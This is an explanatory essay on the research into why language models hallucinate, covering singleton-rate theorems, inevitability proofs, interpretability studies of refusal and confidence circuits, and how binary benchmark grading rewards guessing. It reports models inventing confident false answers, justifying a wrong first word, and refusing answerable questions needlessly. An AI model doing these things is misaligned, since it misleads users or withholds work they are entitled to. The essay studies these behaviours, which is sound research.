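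Alan Turing found a method for estimating how often unseen facts come up, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of items that appear exactly once in a sample, divided by the size of the sample. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and eight of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 8%. With a million observations, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the true value with 99% probability, whatever the distribution.

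The singleton rate, sr, is the same calculation for facts: the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. Suppose there are ten examples. Five give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different person who appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four facts are singletons. The theorem's error rate likewise weights each question by how often it comes up in the training distribution, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors than the theorem's minimum.

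With at least 99% probability, any training algorithm produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The quantity min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and the term containing N accounts for chance variation in which facts the training sample includes.

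Kalai and colleagues use a singleton rate of 20% as an example. With 364 wrong dates, 2/min|E_c| is about 0.5 percentage points. The sampling term is 4.2 points with 10 million training examples and 0.5 points with 1 billion. If δ is zero, subtracting these two terms from 20% gives a minimum error rate of about 15% with 10 million examples and 19% with 1 billion. They also prove that a calibrated model doesn't have to do much worse than this minimum, because an efficient algorithm can keep err below sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

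| Training examples | Minimum error rate | Error rate that a calibrated model can stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

*Calculated from the two formulas, with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0.*

With 100,000 examples, the sampling term is about 33 points and the minimum falls below zero. The proof is therefore too loose to establish anything about small training sets, including whether they are safer.

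The 20% is not a measurement of any company's training text, but Kalai and Vempala give some reasons to think that singletons are common. Developers try to remove duplicates from their data, and minutes of public meetings contain many unremarkable facts that nobody records elsewhere. Kalai and Vempala also note that in many power-law distributions a constant fraction of items appear exactly once, however large the sample. If facts are distributed this way, collecting more text won't solve the problem, because the new text will contain new singletons.

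Their earlier theorem already linked hallucination to the share of facts that appear once, which they call the monofact rate. In its simplest form, and with at least 99% probability, it is

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300·(facts/possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. This version has no prompts and doesn't deal with "I don't know". It also gives no minimum at all for birthdays, since 300/364 is 82%. The theorem is more useful for facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. The 2025 theorem replaces the factor of 300 with 2, which is why it works for birthdays.

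Both theorems also imply that models have no statistical reason to invent some kinds of fact, such as article titles, which usually appear several times, on CVs, institutional web pages and indexes. Yet invented references were among the most notorious errors of early chatbots. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else. The wrong titles that three chatbots gave for Kalai's dissertation may therefore have a different cause from the wrong birthdays.

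### An experiment with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. Each fact was a line of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained each model on 10,000 lines and varied how often facts were repeated, which changed the monofact rate. Each model then generated 10,000 lines. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lines that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

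A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. The result is still consistent with the theorem because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the monofact rate.

Miao and Kearns then made some models miscalibrated on purpose by counting some of the training lines one extra time, without changing the monofact rate. Doing this for 312 of 5,000 lines halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The benefit disappeared as the number of repeated lines approached the full set, because counting every line twice leaves all the proportions unchanged.

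In a second experiment, the researchers further trained four language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. When the rate was lower, the models again made fewer false statements, and they also learned faster. At a monofact rate of about 28%, the researchers repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. This cut the hallucination rate of T5-Small, the smallest T5 model, by roughly 40%.

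The same late repetition made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. This matters because GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is. Miao and Kearns think GPT-2 and T5 probably responded differently because they process text differently. Repeating biographies at the start of training reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by only 8–10%, and repeating them at both the start and the end had little or no effect on any of the four models.

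Even the 40% reduction is less useful than it sounds. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models generated without being asked a question. A model can improve on this measure by talking more about the people it has learned best, as the model in the earlier example could by sticking to 500 birthdays. That doesn't help a user who asks about someone else. Miao and Kearns tested this separately by having the models complete sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is". After the repetition, T5-Small's accuracy on these sentences barely changed, while the model without repetition kept improving. They also warn that a model may become inclined to bring up the repeated facts.

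The statistical support is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. Miao and Kearns report there that hallucination fell significantly in six of eight configurations, but the significance test they describe compares the models' miscalibration before and after the repetition, not their hallucination rates. The version published in February 2026 also lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and employers match Kalai's and Vempala's. The experiments are good evidence that rare facts lead to more hallucination in small models, but a replication by a group with no connection to the theorem would help.

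### Errors with other causes

DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK even though the prompt contained everything needed to answer, so missing facts can't explain the error. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors like this to poor models, meaning that either no setting of the model's parameters could represent the task well or training hasn't found a good setting.

One example is the trigram model, a type of language model common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the two words before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the options are "her mind" and "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model gives each option the same probability in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong half the time, however much text it has trained on.

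The theorem covers this case too. If opt is the lowest err_iiv that any setting of the parameters can achieve, then err is at least 2·opt minus the same two correction terms. For a multiple-choice question with C options and exactly one right answer, err is at least 2(1 − 1/C)·opt, with no correction for miscalibration. In the trigram example, C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the error rate is at least 1/2.

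Letter counting is a less extreme case. DeepSeek-R1 counts the Ds correctly, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that it is simply a better model for this task than DeepSeek-V3, assuming the two had similar training data. They also consider whether the question was too unlike the training text, but think R1's success makes this less important.

Unfamiliar prompts can cause errors even when a model does well on ordinary ones. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text and that some models may get wrong. Kalai and Vempala describe a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No such elves exist, so any list of names would be false. The writer could still break off and admit to having no idea, but this is rare in ordinary text, so a base model will give that continuation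 a low probability.

Both theorems assume that the training text is entirely true, so they leave out the errors that base models copy from it. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when the text contains falsehoods. Unlike errors about singletons, copied errors become more likely with repetition, and a popular misconception may appear thousands of times.

Finally, some questions have a definite answer that no computer can find in practice. Suppose the training text consists of securely encrypted messages paired with their correct decryptions. Without the key, a model can't distinguish the right decryption of a new message from a wrong one. If there are a million possible messages, a calibrated model that does no better than chance will almost always be wrong. Abstaining would be a valid response, but the training text in this example contains no abstentions, so a calibrated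 model wouldn't abstain.

### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination. They treat a model as a computable function, a program that returns an output for any input text. Another computable function, f, gives the single correct output for each input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's for at least one input.

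Their proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models in some class, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and also number all possible inputs. They then define f so that the right answer to input 0 differs from model 0's answer, the right answer to input 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, they define the right answer to input i so that it differs from the answers of all the models from 0 to i. Model 7, for example, is then wrong on input 7 and every later input.

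The weakness of this argument is that the proof starts with the models and then constructs a set of right answers that contradicts them, whereas real facts don't depend on what models output. The birthdays of everyone alive, for example, form a finite list, and a program can store any finite list, so the theorem doesn't show that a model must get any of them wrong.

Xu and colleagues identify some tasks that current models can't always perform. One is to list every string of n characters using an alphabet of two. The list has 2^n entries, which is more than 10^30 when n = 100. Producing it takes exponential time, while current models run in polynomial time, which means that their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They therefore always fail when n is large enough. But few users would ask for such a list, and an incomplete list is very different from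 a confident false date. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain hallucinations on problems that a model has the computational ability to solve, which include most of the factual questions people ask.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, state the claim more strongly and call hallucination-free models "mathematically impossible". One of their arguments uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish running. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for every case. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of corrections would produce a complete solution, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many. This is closer to ordinary use, since programmers ask chatbots whether a loop will terminate. But the argument requires the model to answer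 yes or no every time, so it doesn't apply to a model that can decline to answer.

Their version of the diagonal argument has an error. To show that each model fails infinitely often, they match input k with model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the construction contradicts each model only once. The theorem is still true, because Xu and colleagues' construction works.

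Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice. They prove a stronger version, in which a single set of right answers makes every possible model fail on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm, and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. Both results can be true because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model that failed on every prompt longer than the complete works of Shakespeare would fail on infinitely many prompts, but hardly any user would notice.

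This is a convincing reply to Xu and colleagues, but it doesn't show that hallucination is easy to get rid of. Suzuki and colleagues assume there is enough data, but singletons are a problem because there is too little data about them. They also set aside Kalai and Vempala's theorem because they misread it as being about training data whose distribution differs from the real world's. The theorem assumes that the training documents come from the same distribution that the model has to match.

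Kalai and colleagues use a counterexample to reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and respond "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates.

Whether this refutes Xu and colleagues depends on how we count abstentions. Under their formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever f gives some other answer. Yet they also write that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, which doesn't fit that definition. If a hallucination is a plausible falsehood presented as fact, the counterexample disproves the claim that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala also warn against taking their theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

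The program in the counterexample would make a very poor chatbot. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) and Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas (2025) studied how much a model has to give up to avoid errors, treating this as a trade-off between validity and breadth. Kalai and colleagues summarize this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

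The model that has learned 500 birthdays is a simple example of this trade-off, since it can avoid errors only by never naming a date for the other 500 people. The fixed question-and-answer program isn't subject to the trade-off because it doesn't generalize. Chatbots have to generalize because people ask them for text that nobody has written before. But we can't tell from the trade-off, as summarized, how often a chatbot must be wrong, or how much it would have to leave unsaid to be right.

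The singleton theorem is the most informative of these results about everyday factual errors, because it gives a minimum error rate for a recognizable kind of question. It applies to base models and assumes that prompts come from the same distribution as the training examples, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic. It doesn't depend on the network's design, so it applies equally to the base models behind Grok and ChatGPT. The minimum could still differ between them, because their developers may have used text with different singleton rates.

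The theorem sets no such minimum for the finished chatbots. Post-training can make a model less calibrated, which increases δ and allows it to abstain where a base model would guess. Search can supply facts missing from the training text, and Xu and colleagues concede that their own main theorem doesn't cover models that receive outside knowledge. Developers can therefore build chatbots that guess much less than their base models do. Kalai and colleagues largely blame the remaining guessing on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

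## What happens inside a model when it guesses or declines

A finished chatbot declines some questions that its base model would answer with a guess. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers first gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, so that it worked like a base model, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it in chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and said it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. They partly explained the difference by examining the model's internal activity.

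### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds something to the list of numbers that represents each token. Some additions come from attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and the rest come from blocks of artificial neurons called MLPs. After the last layer, the model uses the resulting list to calculate its scores for the next token.

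A single number in the list rarely means much by itself, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that grow stronger when the text is about a particular thing, such as basketball or Texas. One tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the list using only a few patterns from a very large set. Researchers then read the texts in which a pattern is strong and label it with their interpretation of what it represents.

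A probe is a simpler method. Researchers record a model's activity on many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a formula that predicts the mark from the activity. They often measure the probe's success by its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would get an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would get 1.

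A probe may pick up a pattern that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the pattern while the model is running, either by adding more of it (steering) or by removing it (ablation). A fair test also needs a comparison with random patterns of the same size, because any large disturbance can change the output.

### Familiar names and missing facts

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched two of Google's Gemma 2 models for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested the models on facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The clearest features appeared in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was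 active for Michael Jordan, LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Joordan", a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, and "20 Angry Men".

These features also affected whether the models declined to answer. The chat version of the smaller Gemma model declined only some of 100 questions about unknown names. When the researchers added the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them, and when they removed it, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

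Ferrando and colleagues found the features using autoencoders trained on the base models, but the features controlled refusals in the chat models. So post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. The unknown-name feature also reduced the attention that certain fact-retrieving heads gave to the name. An unfamiliar name therefore both triggers refusals and weakens recall.

Lindsey and colleagues mapped how features of this kind interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute network with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLPs and used it to work out which features strengthened or weakened others. They then checked the results by changing features in the original model.

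In their account, declining is the default. The chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model to begin with an apology. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, however, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the question about Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

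A hallucination can then occur when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by their less famous co-author Josh Batson.

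If this account is right, the risk should be greatest for people famous enough for a model to recognize but not for it to have learned much about them. The wrong titles that three chatbots gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation would fit this pattern, but the researchers who collected them didn't look inside the models.

The evidence for this account is limited. The answer about Karpathy's paper is the only natural hallucination that Lindsey and colleagues analyze in this way. Their method gives them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they publish the successes. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the changes that did work were very large compared with the features' normal activity. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments have a similar weakness, since the pattern they added was about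 twice as large as all the activity already there. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, which seems right.

### The commit-abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. It used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, and half of them could not be answered. Some of these concerned unsolved problems or future events. Others came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or required several documents, one of which was missing.

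The researchers measured whether each model leaned toward answering or declining before it wrote anything. They listed 17 tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin, Δ, is the highest score among the answer tokens minus the highest score among the refusal tokens. A Δ of zero or more indicates a leaning toward answering. The sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered or declined in 97.6% of cases.

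Δ tended to be lower on unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models' activity must contain information about whether a question has an answer. But Δ was still zero or more on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the model responsible by giving each candidate attention head and MLP block an adjustable dial, where 0 switches the part off and 1 leaves it unchanged. An algorithm set the dials to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the tuning twice from these settings, once with pressure to turn every dial up and once with pressure to turn every dial down. The dials of irrelevant parts moved with the pressure. The researchers called a part commitment-promoting if its dial stayed up under downward pressure, and abstention-promoting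 if its dial stayed down under upward pressure. Together these parts form the circuit, which made up 2% to 12% of each model's heads and blocks.

In every model tested, parts that promote answering outnumbered parts that promote abstaining by at least 1.4 to 1 in the first 60% of the layers. The preference for answering grew over about 80% of the layers, even on questions the model ended up declining, and on those questions it then reversed in favor of abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the push to abstain comes late and is often too weak.

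They tested this by multiplying the output of parts of the circuit. Multiplying by three had the expected effects:

| Change | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 30% |
| Commitment-promoting parts × 3 | 21% | 42% |
| Abstention-promoting parts × 3 | 42% | 20% |

*Averages for the ten models in Nguyen and colleagues' study.*

Multiplying the commitment-promoting parts by 1,000 cut needless refusals to below 1%. After the same change to the abstention-promoting parts, the model still answered 26% of unanswerable questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the push to abstain is inherently weaker. A simpler explanation is that such extreme amplification overwhelms almost everything else the model has computed, so its output may well be nonsense, which counts as an answer whenever the first token is outside the list of 17.

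Removing the abstention-promoting parts had roughly the expected effect. The models switched from declining to answering on 17% of the test questions and from answering to declining on 8%. Puzzlingly, removing the commitment-promoting parts also made the models answer more. They switched to answering on 32% of the questions and to declining on only 3%.

The labels may be misleading. The dials sort parts by whether they raise Δ more on answerable or on unanswerable questions, which isn't the same as whether they push towards answering. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, a part that adds 0.3 to Δ on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, although it pushes towards answering both times. By the same rule, a part that lowers Δ slightly on answerable questions and a lot on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, although it works as a useful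 warning should. Removing such parts would make a model answer more. The experiments are good evidence that a small set of parts affects the decision, but weaker evidence for an early push to answer followed by a late correction.

This sequence also seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which a model starts out inclined to decline and stops being so when it recognizes a name. Both could be right about what they measured, since the "can't answer" features could be active long before they affect the score of the first word, and the models and questions were different. Michael Batkin's sport is a fact that the model lacks, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no available answer and don't claim to explain wrong answers to answerable ones. Their findings therefore don't directly cover an invented birthday.

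In both accounts, a model can contain a signal against answering and still answer. In the Karpathy example, recognition of the name suppresses the signal, while in Nguyen and colleagues' account the signal is active but outweighed. Applying both methods to one model and one set of questions would help show how often each happens.

### Changing a model's confidence

A model may recognize a name and still be unsure of the answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether that uncertainty affects the decision to abstain. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options.

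In phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match the models' accuracy on 1,000 other questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o now got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence in phase 1 was the best predictor of whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording, or the availability of relevant text. When its confidence was about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

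GPT-4o nevertheless made poor use of this confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If its other answers stayed the same, it had been right in phase 1 on about 60% of the questions it later declined. Yet Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence, so declining the same number of questions, starting with those it was least confident about, should have left far fewer errors. The prompt may have added to the excess caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, when they all had one.

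In phase 3, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They selected 25 correct answers that the model had strongly preferred to abstaining and 25 that it had preferred only narrowly. They used the difference in average activity between the two groups as a confidence pattern, which they added or subtracted while the model responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions without any change, 66.5% with the strongest subtraction, and 7% with the strongest addition. The change never exceeded about 6% of the existing activity, so this intervention was much gentler than the ones on names.

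This is strong evidence that the pattern affects abstention, but "confidence" may be too strong a name for it. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent a preference for the fifth option. The pattern also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. For every 100 questions, moving from the strongest addition to the strongest subtraction removed about 29 wrong answers and about 30 right ones.

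In phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but they followed the instruction loosely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma rarely abstained under the original wording, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

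### How one error leads to others

Once a model starts to answer, its own words become part of its input, and an early error can lead to more. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, using GPT-4 and the version of GPT-3.5 then used in ChatGPT. They asked 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

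The models almost always began with yes or no, GPT-4 in 96% of its replies and GPT-3.5 in 98%. But checking a prime or tracing a route takes several steps, more than these models can carry out while producing one token. The first word was therefore often wrong, and the models went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 stated that 9677 wasn't prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, when the product is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. GPT-4 answered only 17% of the questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 answered 40% correctly.

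The researchers then presented the false justifications in new conversations, where GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and GPT-3.5 67%. They conclude that the models made many of these claims to stay consistent with the first word rather than because they lacked the information. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) similarly suggests that a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the model's association with further false text. The 87% may overstate how many false claims GPT-4 could recognize, because all of the claims were false and a model with a general tendency to say no would also have rejected most of them. Testing a matching set of true claims would help show whether GPT-4 recognized the errors or just tended to say no.

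Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question led the models to answer every senator question correctly and cut their error rates to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. In the remaining failures, an early mistake in the reasoning often led to later ones. Raising the temperature made little difference.

These error rates describe models from 2023. Reasoning models now write out steps before they answer, which should prevent many wrong first words, although a mistake in an early step could still lead to errors in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about newer models that answer directly. They found that the first token nearly always settled whether the model would answer or decline. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then reversed, so these models could change course but seldom did. The study didn't test whether a wrong first word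 led to false supporting claims.

### Whether a model "knows" that it is wrong

Zhang and colleagues' results are one reason people say that models know when they are wrong. Probes give more direct evidence, though some support the claim better than others. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active in text about undisclosed or uncertain information. Its activation before the model began to answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

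Kumaran and colleagues' probe of Gemma 3 27B did much worse at predicting whether the model was right, with an AUROC of 0.59. That was slightly below the 0.62 they got from the probabilities of the answer options alone. The same internal activity predicted the model's confidence much better, explaining up to 58% of the variation. When a model is confident and wrong, its activity may contain little or no sign of the error.

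The two AUROCs may differ partly because of the questions. Ferrando and colleagues mixed names that were very familiar to the models with names that were completely unfamiliar. That mix makes errors easier to predict than they are on SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions.

There is some evidence that these signals carry over to new material. Ferrando and colleagues' uncertainty feature worked across films, songs and cities. Their features for known and unknown names also responded mostly as expected to the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of their circuit to decide when a model should abstain. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% on the three benchmarks used for training, and by an average of about 7 points on two new benchmarks.

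Those two benchmarks also consist of answerable and unanswerable questions, so they don't test whether the classifier would catch an ordinary factual error. Most of the gain on the original benchmarks came from fewer needless refusals, which fell from 32% to 13%. The published averages imply that answers to unanswerable questions fell only from 30% to about 25%.

A model can have a reliable internal signal that doesn't affect its answer. Gemma 2 2B's internal activity distinguished known names from unknown ones, but when Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still favored "yes". Kumaran and colleagues found only a modest correlation, about 0.3 to 0.4, between the confidence models stated in words and the confidence calculated from their probabilities. So when a chatbot says it is sure, that is an imperfect guide even to its own probabilities.

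Part of the reason is that the model has to turn all its activity into a score for each token. Nguyen and colleagues' Δ is essentially a sum of contributions from many parts, so two questions can have the same total from different contributions. Their classifier used the separate contributions, which helped it distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.78 for Δ alone.

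A probe also has an advantage over the model because researchers fit it to examples they have already marked right or wrong. Pretraining doesn't require a model to turn the signal the probe detects into "I don't know", so developers have to create that connection in post-training by rewarding the model for declining when the signal is present.

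## Why further training leaves the guessing in place

Chatbots still guess after their training is finished. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that they asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. All three gave wrong answers instead of replying "I don't know". GPT-5 replied that the letters can have several meanings and offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund whose initials don't match, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

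The paper appeared in Nature in April 2026 and develops the same four researchers' 2025 argument that benchmarks are largely to blame.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of being right, it earns p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. For example, a model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 people it has no information about will get about 2.7 right and 997 wrong on average. Its average score of 2.7 points is still higher than the 0 points earned by a model that declines all 1,000 questions.

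Kalai and colleagues prove that under binary grading, abstaining is never the better choice, however uncertain the model is about the right answer. There are only finitely many plausible answers and one of them must be correct, so at least one has a nonzero chance of earning credit, while an abstention has none.

A benchmark score doesn't change a model by itself, but the same scoring enters training when developers use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In a common method called GRPO, the model responds to each question several times, and the training software compares each reward with the average for that question. Suppose one of eight responses is a lucky guess, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 1/8, so the lucky guess is 7/8 above average and the other seven responses are 1/8 below it. Training therefore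 makes the lucky guess more likely and treats "I don't know" exactly like a wrong answer.

If all eight responses earn no reward, none of them differs from the average and the question has no effect on the model. This kind of reward should therefore encourage guessing mainly on questions that the model sometimes gets right. It does little to directly encourage guessing a stranger's birthday, although a habit of always answering could carry over to such questions.

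### Accuracy with and without guessing

In a September 2025 post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini, the older model, has slightly higher accuracy but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the answers each model gave, 46% of GPT-5-thinking-mini's were right, compared with 24% of o4-mini's. SimpleQA's own combined score, F, also favors the newer model, by 0.30 to 0.24. o4-mini comes out ahead only if we look at accuracy alone, which is the figure that companies often quote.

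Since these are different models, comparing them doesn't show how much either one gains by guessing. The Nature paper gives a better indication because it tests the newer model, which OpenAI calls GPT-5-mini in its service for developers, under two sets of instructions. With the ordinary prompt, the model got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer 63.2%. Kalai and colleagues then told it that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should guess if unsure. This time it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and declined only 1.5%. The instruction produced almost ten extra wrong answers for every extra right one, but it also raised the model's accuracy above o4-mini's, which was 20.2% under the same instruction.

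### The survey of benchmarks

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards that they consulted in June 2025. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which each combine several tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. They include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, as well as SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software fix passes a set of tests. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, a guess may score better than an abstention, because the grader is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors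 or hallucinations.

Humanity's Last Exam reports how far models' stated confidence is from their accuracy, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error isn't a proper measure of hallucination, since a model could get every question wrong and still be perfectly calibrated by reporting 0% confidence each time.

The survey is good evidence of how prominent tests worked in mid-2025, but it is less clear that these tests cause chatbots to invent facts. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and it's hard to see when a model should abstain from that. Several others test mathematics. These tests could lead chatbots to invent birthdays only if a habit of answering carries over between very different tasks, which the survey doesn't test. HELM also has hundreds of tests beyond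 its main leaderboard, some of which accept "I don't know".

### A remedy that lowers accuracy

The Nature paper also reports an experiment on whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, the researchers ran four reasoning models on SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

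| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
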